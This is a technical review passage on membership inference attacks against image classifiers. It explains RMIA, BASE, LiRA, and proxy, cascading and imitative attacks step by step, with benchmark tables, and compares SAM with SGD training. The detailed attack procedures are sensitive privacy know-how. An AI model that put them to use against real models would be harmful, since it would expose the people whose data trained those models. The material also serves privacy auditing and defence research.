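The half-point gain may understate the value of per-image thresholds. In a toy problem with Gaussian data, where the exact τ is known, separate thresholds worked clearly better than a shared one. On CIFAR-10 the estimated thresholds clustered around one value, and Sablayrolles and colleagues thought that the training images varied too much for good estimates. Accuracy is also a poor test, because the loss threshold fails mainly at low false-positive rates, and they did not measure performance there.

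They then trained two larger networks on half of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and attacked them with MALT. They varied the data augmentation, the random flips and crops applied to the training images.

| Network | Augmentation | Correctness baseline | MALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None | 76.3% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-101 | Flips, small crops | 69.5% | 77.4% |
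| ResNet-101 | Flips, full crops | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16 | None | 77.4% | 90.8% |
| VGG-16 | Flips, small crops | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 | Flips, full crops | 63.8% | 64.3% |

The 90% figures come from networks trained without augmentation, which is unusual for image classifiers. Against a VGG-16 trained with the strongest augmentation, MALT's advantage was 0.286, and a baseline that used only whether the prediction was correct reached 0.276, so using the loss added almost nothing.

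### RMIA: comparing an image with the population

Zarifzadeh and colleagues took a different route to per-image difficulty in their robust membership inference attack, RMIA. If the image x was not in the training set, they reason, some other image z from the population took its place. They therefore ask how much more probable the target's weights are with x in the training set than with z. Bayes' rule turns this into a comparison of two ratios:

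Pr(θ | x) / Pr(θ | z) = [Pr(x | θ) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z | θ) / Pr(z)]

Here Pr(x | θ) is the pseudo-likelihood from the target model, and Pr(x) is its average over shadow models. The attack works as follows:

1. Divide the target's true-class probability for x by the shadow models' average for x. Call the result R(x).
2. Compute R(z) in the same way for many population images z.
3. Count the share of these images for which R(x)/R(z) is at least γ.
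4. Flag x as a member if the share is at least β.

Suppose the target gives x a true-class probability of 0.99 and the shadow models average 0.60, while for z the target gives 0.95 and the shadow models average 0.90. Then R(x) = 1.65 and R(z) = 1.06, a ratio of about 1.56, so x wins this comparison with γ = 1. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used γ = 2 in their experiments, and with that value x would win only if the shadow models' average for x were 0.47 or lower. They found that the choice of γ hardly matters, because the attacker can compensate by changing β.

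In the online version of the attack, half of the shadow models behind Pr(x) trained on x. Since this means training new models for every image the attacker wants to test, there is also a cheaper offline version that uses only models that did not train on x. It estimates the missing half by assuming that training on an image moves its average probability part of the way towards 1:

Pr(x) ≈ ½ · [(1 + a) · Pr_OUT(x) + (1 − a)]

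Pr_OUT(x) is the average over the models that did not train on x, and the attacker chooses a by using one model to attack another. For CIFAR-10, Zarifzadeh and colleagues used a = 0.3. This raises an OUT average of 0.60 to 0.74, which lowers R(x) in the example from 1.65 to 1.34. The correction also limits the ratios of very hard images. An image with an OUT average of 0.01 could reach a ratio of 100 without the correction, but at most 2.8 with it.

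The next table compares offline RMIA with a plain loss threshold, which uses no shadow models. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Measure | Loss threshold | RMIA, 1 shadow model | RMIA, 127 shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUC | 0.582 | 0.686 | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.01% FPR | 0.01% | 1.19% | 4.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUC | 0.759 | 0.872 | 0.906 |
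| CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.01% FPR | 0.01% | 2.06% | 11.45% |
| CINIC-10 | AUC | 0.669 | 0.790 | 0.823 |
| CINIC-10 | TPR at 0.01% FPR | 0.01% | 0.86% | 5.07% |

A single shadow model provides most of the improvement in AUC, so even a crude estimate of difficulty is useful. Finding members at very low false-positive rates takes many more models. On ImageNet, one shadow model raised AUC from 0.645 to 0.722, but the attack found only 0.06% of members at a 0.01% false-positive rate, compared with 0.45% using four models.

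Part of RMIA's lead in the table comes from extra queries, because it combines results for 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image. With one query per image and 127 shadow models, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.687 and its TPR was 2.42%. The form of the pseudo-likelihood mattered much less. Zarifzadeh and colleagues tried the softmax and three variants on CIFAR-10, and every AUC was between 0.686 and 0.692.

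The population images contribute less than the attack's design suggests. With one query per image, the score depends on x only through R(x) and never falls as R(x) rises, so comparing x with population images can't reverse the order of two candidates tested against the same model. It can create ties if there are few population images, which probably explains why online RMIA's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.587 with 25 population images, compared with 0.692 with 25,000.

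### BASE: the Bayes-optimal rule with shadow models

Lassila and colleagues returned to the 2019 rule and replaced its intractable average with a plain average over K shadow models. Their attack, BASE, computes

P(member) = σ( −ℓ(θ, z) − log[(1/K) · Σₖ exp(−ℓ(θₖ, z))] + log(λ/(1 − λ)) )

where θ₁, …, θ_K are the shadow models. This is the rule of Sablayrolles and colleagues with T = 1 and an estimated τ. Since exp(−ℓ) is the true-class probability, the formula at even prior odds simplifies to p/(p + p̄), where p is the target's probability and p̄ is the shadow models' average. The two images in the RMIA example score 0.99/(0.99 + 0.60) = 0.62 and 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51.

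BASE ranks images by p/p̄, which is RMIA's R(x). Lassila and colleagues proved that BASE and RMIA with γ = 1 are equivalent, meaning that for any threshold in one attack, some threshold in the other flags exactly the same images. RMIA's hypothesis test and the 2019 Bayesian argument thus lead to the same attack.

BASE takes less computation than RMIA because it queries the models only with the image under test, while RMIA also needs their outputs on the population images. The difference is large for an attacker who tests a few images but smaller in an audit of thousands, because RMIA can reuse the population outputs for every image and both attacks still require training the shadow models.

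Lassila and colleagues mostly tested networks that classify nodes in a graph, but they also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and report that BASE matches or exceeds earlier attacks. Because of the equivalence, results for online RMIA should roughly apply to BASE. Kim and colleagues tested online RMIA on classifiers trained with SGD and found that, at 0.1% FPR, it detected 4.8% of members on CIFAR-10 and 21.0% on CIFAR-100.

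The output of BASE is useful for ranking images, but it is not a reliable probability. On CIFAR-10 with 32 shadow models, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to a nominal membership probability of 0.69. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, about 98% of flagged images would be members if members and non-members were equally common. One likely reason for the gap is that T = 1 assumes far more randomness than SGD training has. Another is that the online version includes shadow models trained on the image, which raise p̄ and so lower the score. The derivation calls for shadow models that were not trained on the image.

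RMIA's score has a similar problem. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that with γ = 1 the attacker can choose the false-positive rate in advance, because it equals 1 − β. Lassila and colleagues found that this does not hold in general: for a false-positive rate of 1%, β had to be about 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, not 0.99. The choice of population images may explain the disagreement. Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared each candidate only with non-members of the target's training set, which a real attacker could not identify. A random sample of the population may also contain members, whose high ratios lower the rank of non-members. An attacker who sets β = 0.99 would then get fewer false positives than intended, but would also miss members. Lassila and colleagues suggest attacking some of the shadow models first and using the threshold that works on them.

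Newer work tries to reduce the number of shadow models. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2026) proposes training only one and fitting a Gaussian distribution around its weights (a Laplace approximation). The attacker then samples from this distribution to estimate the range of scores an image would get. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, Brännvall (2026) found that beyond roughly 32 to 64 shadow models, modeling each image's scores with Gaussian distributions, as Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack does, works better than the simple average in BASE and RMIA.

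## Comparing an image's logit with shadow models

BASE and RMIA reduce the shadow models' outputs on an image to one average. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, also accounts for how much those outputs vary. It separates the scores of shadow models trained on the image from those of shadow models that were not, and measures which group the target model's score fits better.

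### How LiRA works

LiRA tests two hypotheses against each other: the target's training set contained the image, or it did not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the likelihood ratio gives the highest TPR at any given FPR. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the image is a member, divided by its probability if the image is a non-member.

The test would ideally use the target's weights, but their probability is unknown, so Carlini and colleagues use a single number instead, the target's logit-scaled confidence on the image. An attacker can estimate this number's distribution by training many similar models. The lemma then guarantees that the test is the best only among tests based on this number, and only if the estimated distributions are right.

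The attack has six steps:

1. Collect a dataset that includes the images to be tested, and train K shadow models on random halves of it, so that each image is in the training sets of exactly half the models.
2. For one image, compute the score φ = log(p/(1 − p)) with every shadow model, where p is the true-class probability.
3. Compute the mean μ_in and variance σ²_in of the scores from models that trained on the image, and μ_out and σ²_out for the others.
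4. Query the target model with the image and compute its score s.
5. Compute the ratio Λ = g(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / g(s; μ_out, σ²_out), where g(s; μ, σ²) = exp(−(s − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) is the Gaussian density.
6. Flag the image as a member if Λ exceeds a threshold.

The attack uses the same K shadow models for every image in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 64 for ImageNet. They could train a CIFAR model in six minutes, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours.

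Suppose the target gives an image a true-class probability of 0.995, so s = 5.29. The IN scores have mean 6 and standard deviation 1, and the OUT scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5. The IN density at 5.29 is 0.311 and the OUT density is 0.083, so Λ is about 3.8. If members and non-members are equally common, the image is a member with probability 3.8/4.8, or about 0.79.

The same probability of 0.995 can also be evidence against membership. For an easy image with an IN mean of 7, an OUT mean of 6.5 and standard deviations of 1, the ratio is 0.48.

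Because LiRA fits a separate width to each distribution, it can treat extreme confidence as evidence against membership. In the first example, Λ rises to a maximum of about 55 at s = 8.4 and then falls, because the OUT distribution is wider and eventually has the higher density. At s = 13, a true-class probability of 0.999998, the ratio is only 0.15. That score is far outside the range of either group of shadow models, so the fitted curves there are guesswork.

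### Why the attack uses logits

A Gaussian is symmetric and unbounded, while probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Models' true-class probabilities for an easy image bunch up just below 1. The loss, −log p, spreads out probabilities near 0, but it almost equals 1 − p when p is near 1, so the losses of easy images bunch up just above 0. The logit-scaled confidence, log p − log(1 − p), spreads out both ends. Carlini and colleagues plotted all three quantities, and only the logit-scaled confidence was close to a pair of bell curves. They observed this in their own models and gave no proof that it holds for others.

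Computing the score directly from p can fail because computers store numbers with limited precision. Take a confident classifier with logits of 20 for the correct class and 0 and −1 for the others. The two wrong classes have a combined probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic p rounds to exactly 1, so 1 − p is zero and has no logarithm. Carlini and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the wrong classes:

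φ = log pᵧ − log Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ

Here y is the correct class. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but this one gives the correct value, 19.7, in the example. It requires the probabilities of all classes, so an attacker who sees only the true-class probability cannot use it.

An attacker with access to the logits can skip the softmax and subtract the largest wrong-class logit from the correct-class logit. For the logits (6, 2, 1), this margin is 4, while the logit-scaled confidence is 3.69. Carlini and colleagues found that the margin works about as well and recommend it because it is simpler to compute. The choice of score changed the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates by orders of magnitude, although the AUCs were all between 68% and 72%.

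Variances take more data to estimate than means. With fewer than 64 shadow models, Carlini and colleagues got better results by estimating one IN variance and one OUT variance across all images, while keeping separate means for each image. With 1,024 models, separate variances for each image were slightly better, with a TPR of 8.4% at 0.1% FPR, compared with 7.9% for shared variances. Beyond 64 models, each additional one helped less.

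### The offline version

The attack described above is the online version. Like RMIA, LiRA also has an offline version, which has only OUT scores because none of its shadow models trained on the image. It therefore measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member:

Λ_offline = 1 − Pr(Z > s), where Z is Gaussian with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out

In the first example, s is 1.53 standard deviations above the OUT mean, which gives 0.937. About 6% of models that did not train on the image would give it a score at least that high.

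The offline score does not account for how much training on the image would have changed the result, so it can rank two images in the opposite order from the likelihood ratio. Suppose the target gives the easy image from the second example a score of 8.5. This is two standard deviations above its OUT mean, so its offline score is 0.977, higher than the first image's 0.937. But its likelihood ratio is only 2.4, lower than the first image's 3.8, because 8.5 is also well above the IN mean of 7.

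In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the offline attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR was at most 20% lower, in relative terms, than the online attack's with the same number of shadow models.

### What each component adds

Carlini and colleagues started with a plain loss threshold and added the components of LiRA one at a time. The table shows TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10, and each row includes the components above it where they apply.

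| Component | Same threshold for all images | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-image threshold | not used | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Logit scaling | 0.1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Gaussian fitting | not used | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Several altered copies of the image | 0.1% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

Logit scaling does almost nothing without per-image thresholds, because easy non-members still score as high as members.

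Logit scaling more than triples the TPR when thresholds are based on OUT models. The offline attack at this stage subtracts the average OUT score from the target's score, so the scale determines which differences look large. Suppose training on an easy image raises its true-class probability from 0.99 to 0.9999. Its loss falls by only 0.01, while a hard image's loss might vary between 1 and 2 across models for unrelated reasons. On the logit scale, the easy image's score rises by 4.6, while the hard image's varies by 1.3.

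In the online attack, most of the gain comes from Gaussian fitting. Before that step, the threshold is the midpoint m between the IN and OUT means, so the attack ranks images by s − m. If both distributions have the same variance σ², the logarithm of LiRA's ratio is

log Λ = (μ_in − μ_out)(s − m) / σ²

The Gaussian version thus multiplies the distance from the midpoint by the gap between the means and divides the result by the variance. Suppose two images have the same variance and are both 1 above their midpoints, but one has a gap of 3 and the other a gap of 0.3. Midpoint thresholds rank them equally, while LiRA's log-likelihood ratio is ten times as large for the image with the larger gap. This matters at low false-positive rates because LiRA ranks images lower when training has little effect on them.

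### Results in 2021 and 2026

Carlini and colleagues then compared LiRA with earlier attacks, using the same 256 shadow models for every attack that needed them. The columns show TPR at 0.1% FPR and balanced accuracy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 TPR | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 59.6% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
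| Song and Mittal | 0.1% | 59.5% | 1.4% | 77.3% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 56.3% | 7.4% | 69.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

The generalisation gap did not predict these low-FPR results well. The ImageNet classifier had a much larger gap than the CIFAR-10 classifier, yet LiRA identified fewer of its members at low false-positive rates. Carlini and colleagues also found CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps whose vulnerability differed by a factor of 100.

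These scores are five years old but still effective. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues trained models on 256 random halves of the training data, attacked one model and used the others as shadow models. Against classifiers trained with SGD, LiRA had a TPR at 0.1% FPR of 8.8% on CIFAR-10 and 27.0% on CIFAR-100. Its attack accuracy was 64.2% on CIFAR-10 and 82.9% on CIFAR-100.

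If members and non-members are equally common, about 99% of the images flagged at these rates are members. If only 1% of candidates are members, the share falls to about 47% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100. The attack also misses 91% of CIFAR-10 members at this threshold.

Both experiments favor the attacker because the shadow models train on random halves of the same collection as the target. Carlini and colleagues used CINIC-10 to test how much this matters. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models trained on separate images from the same source as the target's. When the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on images from ImageNet, the TPR fell, but the AUC unexpectedly rose.

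Knowing the target's architecture matters less. Against a publicly available ResNet-34, the TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 5% to 4% when the shadow models were ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s instead of ResNet-34s.

### LiRA against RMIA

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed RMIA partly because LiRA needs many shadow models. In an offline test on CIFAR-100 with a single shadow model, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's, and its TPR with no false positives was about ten times as high. They argue that RMIA is better at every false-positive rate because LiRA does not test whether an image's score is unusual for the population.

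Kim and colleagues' results do not support the broader claim. The table shows their figures for SGD-trained models.

| Dataset and version | LiRA AUC | RMIA AUC | LiRA TPR at 0.1% FPR | RMIA TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, online | 73.0% | 71.4% | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100, online | 92.6% | 90.4% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| CIFAR-10, offline | 54.1% | 69.4% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, offline | 76.2% | 86.8% | 16.9% | 17.3% |

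With many shadow models, online LiRA outperforms RMIA on both measures, and on CIFAR-10 it finds almost twice as many members. Kim and colleagues call the differences between the online attacks modest and suggest that the ranking depends on the network, the training procedure and RMIA's population images. However, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, found the same ranking with a different network. At 0.1% FPR, online LiRA detected 8.45% of CIFAR-10 members and 37.62% of CIFAR-100 members, compared with 5.24% and 30.13% for RMIA.

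The difference probably comes from how the attacks summarise the shadow models. RMIA divides the target's probability by an average probability, which provides little evidence about easy images. If the OUT models typically give an image a probability of 0.99 and the target gives it 0.9999, RMIA's ratio is barely above 1. On the logit scale, the same increase is from 4.6 to 9.2, which is about three standard deviations if the OUT scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. LiRA needs a good estimate of the spread to use this evidence, and a single shadow model cannot provide one. The population comparison is a less likely explanation for RMIA's advantage with few models, because it has little effect on how images rank.

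In Kim and colleagues' offline tests, the two attacks perform almost equally at 0.1% FPR, but LiRA's AUC on CIFAR-10 is close to that of random guessing. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues describe LiRA as treating a low likelihood under the OUT distribution as evidence of membership, whereas Carlini and colleagues' formula counts only unusually high scores. In the first example, a score of 0.71 is as far below the OUT mean as 5.29 is above it, so a rule based on likelihood alone would treat both as equally strong evidence of membership, even though the low score suggests that the image is not a member.

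In Du and colleagues' offline results, RMIA detected 2.60% of members on CIFAR-10 and LiRA 0.78%, but on CIFAR-100 LiRA detected 8.56% and RMIA 6.64%. An attacker should therefore prefer RMIA when they have few shadow models, and LiRA when they can train a hundred or more on the images in question.

### Borrowing IN scores from similar images

Offline LiRA has no IN scores for the image under test, but its shadow models did train on other images, and the attacker knows which. The proxy attack of Du and colleagues uses these as substitutes:

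1. Train 256 shadow models before seeing any image to be tested.
2. When an image arrives, collect its OUT scores from all the shadow models.
3. Find similar images in the attacker's own data, and collect their scores from the shadow models that trained on them.
4. Fit a Gaussian to each set of scores and compute LiRA's density ratio.

Du and colleagues tried three sets of substitutes: all the attacker's images, images of the same class, and the ten most similar images. They measured similarity with CLIP, a pretrained network that converts images into vectors. Using images of the same class worked better than using all the attacker's images. Choosing the ten most similar images helped further on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, where the digits in a class already look much alike.

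At 0.1% FPR, the proxy attack raised offline LiRA's TPR from 0.78% to 3.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.56% to 11.5% on CIFAR-100. It needs no additional models, so the total running time on CIFAR-10 rose only from 5.82 to 5.85 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The method depends on the attacker having suitable images, and performance fell noticeably when the target was trained on CIFAR-10 but the attacker had only ImageNet images.

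### Using members the attacker has already found

LiRA tests each image separately, although finding one member can help identify another. Suppose a dataset contains two nearly identical photographs of a ship, A and B. A model trained on A will be confident about B even if it never trained on B. If the attacker knows that A is a member, they should compare the target's score for B with scores from shadow models that all trained on A. Otherwise the OUT scores for B come from some models that trained on A and some that did not, which makes their distribution unnecessarily wide.

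Du and colleagues' cascading attack applies this idea to a whole collection:

1. Run an ordinary attack such as LiRA on all the images.
2. Select the images with the clearest results, called anchors, as presumed members and non-members.
3. Train a new set of shadow models that include every presumed member and exclude every presumed non-member.
4. Attack again and select more anchors. Stop after ten rounds, or earlier if a round finds too few new ones.
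5. Compute the final scores with the shadow models from all rounds.

The attacker chooses the anchor thresholds by attacking one of the shadow models, whose members are known. To count as a presumed member, an image must score higher than every non-member of that model. The rule for presumed non-members allows a few mistakes, because at low false-positive rates, mistaking a member for a non-member does less damage than the reverse.

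With LiRA as the starting attack, cascading raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 8.45% to 9.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.62% to 45.37% on CIFAR-100. The running time rose from 5.82 to 34.83 hours on CIFAR-10 and from 10.20 to 71.48 hours on CIFAR-100. LiRA's performance had levelled off at about 256 shadow models, so training more models does not alone explain the improvement. A smaller variant with 64 shadow models per round also outperformed LiRA in the same running time.

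Cascading works best when the attacker has many candidates from the same collection. On MNIST, testing 60,000 images together gave a TPR of 2.10% at 0.1% FPR. Testing them in groups of 100 gave 1.45%, and testing them one at a time gave 1.23%, the same as the original LiRA. The method suits a developer auditing an entire training set better than an outsider testing a single image.

### Copying the target's logits

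Ordinary shadow models imitate only how the target was trained. Two networks trained on the same images but started from different random weights can give an image quite different scores. An attacker can reduce this variation by training the shadow models to reproduce the target's outputs, which is called distillation.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ℓ-Leaks*, did this with the target's logits. The attacker sends their own images to the target and converts the returned logits into probabilities with a softmax temperature T above 1. This keeps more information about the wrong classes. An image of a 2 might look somewhat like a 3 but not at all like a 7, and a very confident softmax output almost hides the difference. The shadow model then trains on the loss

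L = α · T² · KL(target, shadow) + β · CE(shadow, label)

The KL divergence measures how far the shadow model's softened probabilities are from the target's, and CE is the cross-entropy loss on the correct label. The factor T² offsets how much the gradients shrink at high temperatures, and α and β weight the two terms. The attacker then trains a classifier on the shadow model's outputs to recognise that model's members, and applies the classifier to the target's outputs.

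The paper reports that the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, rose from 0.80 with an ordinary shadow model to 0.94 with softened logits on CIFAR-10, and from 0.62 to 0.91 on MNIST. The shadow model did not need to have the same architecture as the target. Even with a fully connected shadow model, which lacks the layers that image classifiers normally use, the attack scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10.

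These scores are hard to interpret. On a balanced test set, an F1 of 0.91 requires at least 90% accuracy, but the best of the seven attacks that Li, Li and Ribeiro tested on MNIST averaged only 52%. F1 also depends heavily on how common members are. Flagging every image as a member scores 0.67 when half the images are members, and would score 0.90 on a test set with the same mix as the MNIST attack classifier's training data (45,000 members and 10,000 non-members). *ℓ-Leaks* doesn't report TPR at a low FPR or compare its attack with LiRA, so it shows that copying logits is feasible, but not that doing so identifies members reliably.

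Du, Chen and colleagues, in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, published at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, tested the idea at low false-positive rates. Their shadow models, called imitators, first train normally on the attacker's images and then switch to matching the target's log-probabilities:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · (log pᵢ(imitator) − log pᵢ(target))²

The correct class and the target's most likely wrong class each get 1 + √c times the weight of any other class, where c is the number of classes. With ten classes, each of these two gets about 25.5% of the total weight, and each of the other eight gets about 6.1%. The weighting suits the attack's score, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the same two classes and equals the logit margin that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

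The imitators provide the OUT scores because they were not trained on the image under test. To get IN scores, the attacker returns to the model as it was before the switch and continues training it with ordinary cross-entropy. In the online attack, the training data includes the image under test. The offline attack instead trains on 100 images per class on which the target has a very low loss, and uses the scores of those in the same class as the image under test, much like the proxy attack.

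Ten imitators are too few to estimate variances well, so the final score uses only the means:

Λ_imitative = (s − μ_out)² − (s − μ_in)² = 2(μ_in − μ_out)(s − m)

This score is LiRA's log-ratio with the variance treated as a constant. It still favours images on which training has a large effect. In the example with s = 5.29 and means of 6 and 3, the score is 4.76. When Du, Chen and colleagues used many more imitators, fitting Gaussians worked better than using the means alone.

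On a single A100 GPU, the online attack on CIFAR-10 took 7 hours, compared with 142 hours for LiRA with 256 shadow models. The time saved is smaller when testing several target models, because imitators copy only one target, while LiRA's shadow models can be reused against any target trained in the same way on the same kind of data.

### How much the newer attacks gain over LiRA

The next table compares each attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR with LiRA's in the same paper and setting. The last column gives the attack's running time on CIFAR-10 as a multiple of LiRA's.

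| Attack | CIFAR-10, LiRA | CIFAR-10, new attack | CIFAR-100, LiRA | CIFAR-100, new attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading, online | 8.45% | 9.71% | 37.62% | 45.37% | 6.0 |
| Imitative, online | 2.60% | 3.61% | 18.03% | 19.82% | 0.05 |
| Proxy, offline | 0.78% | 3.29% | 8.56% | 11.5% | 1.0 |
| Imitative, offline | 0.94% | 3.42% | 2.71% | 7.32% | 0.05 |

The gains are larger offline because offline LiRA has no IN scores, and both new attacks supply a substitute. The imitative paper also tested the proxy attack offline. The imitative attack had higher TPRs, at 3.42% against 1.84% on CIFAR-10 and 7.32% against 5.01% on CIFAR-100.

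The online result for imitators is less convincing because the LiRA baseline is weak. Du, Chen and colleagues measured a TPR of 2.60% for LiRA on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models, while the other three papers found between 8.4% and 8.8%. The imitators reached 3.61%, well below LiRA's results in those three papers. The networks and data splits differ, so this does not prove that LiRA is stronger, but it remains unclear whether ten imitators can match LiRA when it performs as well as it did in the other papers.

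Another of their measurements, on CIFAR-100, suggests that the baseline was flawed because its shadow models differed systematically from the target. They calculated how many standard deviations the target's score was from the mean of the corresponding shadow-model scores. If the target and the shadow models are trained in the same way on random halves of the same data, these distances should themselves have a standard deviation close to 1. It was 2.82 on members and 2.50 on non-members for ordinary shadow models, but 1.02 and 0.94 for imitators. Imitation may therefore be most useful when an attacker cannot reproduce the target's training closely.

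The best evidence for training shadow models to copy the target's logits comes from a test in which Du, Chen and colleagues changed only how the shadow models were trained. In the online attack on CIFAR-10, the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 1.78% with ordinary shadow models, 2.78% with standard distillation and 3.61% with the weighted loss. In the offline attack, it was 1.46%, 2.46% and 3.42%. Shadow models that learned only from the target's predicted labels still reached 2.03% offline, so withholding the target's probabilities while the attacker trains the shadow models would remove only part of the gain.

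## Sharpness-aware minimisation against plain SGD

How much a classifier leaks about its training data depends on the training algorithm as well as on the data. Two algorithms can fit the same training set perfectly and still produce weights that score new images differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a variant of SGD that usually gives higher test accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers trained with SAM were more accurate than those trained with plain SGD but also leaked more.

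### How SAM changes a training step

SGD takes a small batch of training images, computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves the weights w a short distance against it:

w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate. SGD tries to make the loss low at w itself. SAM looks for weights where the loss stays low throughout a small ball around w:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

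The quantity in brackets equals L(w) plus the sharpness, which is the largest rise in loss within the ball of radius ρ.

Suppose a network has two minima, one with a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and the other with a loss of 0.02 and a curvature of 4. At a distance of 0.1, the loss rises by half the curvature times 0.1², so the worst losses are 0.50 and 0.04. The second minimum is therefore better under SAM's objective, even though its own loss is higher.

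Nobody can search a ball with millions of dimensions, so SAM approximates the worst point with one extra gradient:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction of g, where the loss rises fastest.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary descent step with the second gradient.

Each step needs two gradients, so it costs about twice as much as a step of SGD.

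Kim and colleagues checked that SAM had found flatter minima on CIFAR-100 by estimating the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. The trace was 84 for SAM and 308 for SGD. However, *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can converge to a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists.

### More accurate and easier to attack

Classifiers that generalise better are usually expected to leak less, and Jebreel and Sánchez found that measures against overfitting weaken LiRA. However, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that even models that do not overfit can leak information about a small subset of their training data.

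Kim, Royset and colleagues first posted their results as *On Memorization and Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023), then expanded and retitled the paper for ICLR 2026. They trained a 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, using the same learning-rate schedule for SGD and SAM (ρ = 0.1), and kept the weights with the best validation accuracy. They also trained a ResNet-18 on EyePACS, a set of 35,126 retinal photographs that clinicians graded for diabetic eye disease.

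The confidence attack, which according to the paper's formula thresholds the maximum class probability, worked better against SAM than against plain SGD on all three datasets. The attacks that use shadow models also worked better against SAM.

| Attack and measure | Dataset | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, accuracy | CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Confidence, accuracy | CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 79.1% |
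| Confidence, accuracy | EyePACS | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| Online LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10 | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Online LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Offline LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| Offline LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100 | 16.9% | 19.4% |
| Offline RMIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Offline RMIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100 | 17.3% | 18.9% |

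Test accuracy was also higher with SAM than with SGD. Over five runs in the 2023 version, it averaged 96.5% with SAM and 95.9% with SGD on CIFAR-10, and 82.0% with SAM and 79.9% with SGD on CIFAR-100. It was also higher with SAM on EyePACS.

The relative difference is largest at low false-positive rates, which matter most to the attacker. With 25,000 members of CIFAR-10 and a limit of 25 false alarms, online LiRA finds about 2,200 members if the target was trained with SGD and 3,125 if it was trained with SAM. If only 1% of candidates are members, the share of flagged images that are members is about 47% with SGD and 56% with SAM.

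In a single CIFAR-10 run that the 2023 version reports in detail, SAM produced a smaller generalisation gap than SGD (3.5 percentage points against 4.0) but gave the confidence attack a larger advantage. Both optimisers reached 100% training accuracy. The attack's advantage was 4.7 times the gap with SGD and about 6.6 times with SAM. A developer who chose the classifier with the smaller gap would therefore choose the one that leaks more.

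The network design does not seem to explain the result. The best attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.9% to 60.1% with a ResNet-18 and from 61.6% to 64.4% with an Inception-v4. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 74.3% to 77.5% with the ResNet-18 and from 77.2% to 80.8% with the Inception-v4.

### Where the pattern breaks

The clearest exception is an attack that uses only predicted labels. The attacker queries the target model with 162 shifted and mirrored copies of an image and flags the image as a member if the model classifies enough of them correctly. In the 2023 version, this attack's accuracy fell from 56.4% with SGD to 54.0% with SAM on CIFAR-10, and from 69.2% to 65.4% on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy also fell for the other two network designs.

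This is likely because the attack works much like the correctness baseline. A classifier that generalises better also labels more altered copies of non-members correctly, so counting correct labels separates members from non-members less well. The extra leakage from SAM is in the confidence scores, and an attacker who sees only labels cannot use it directly.

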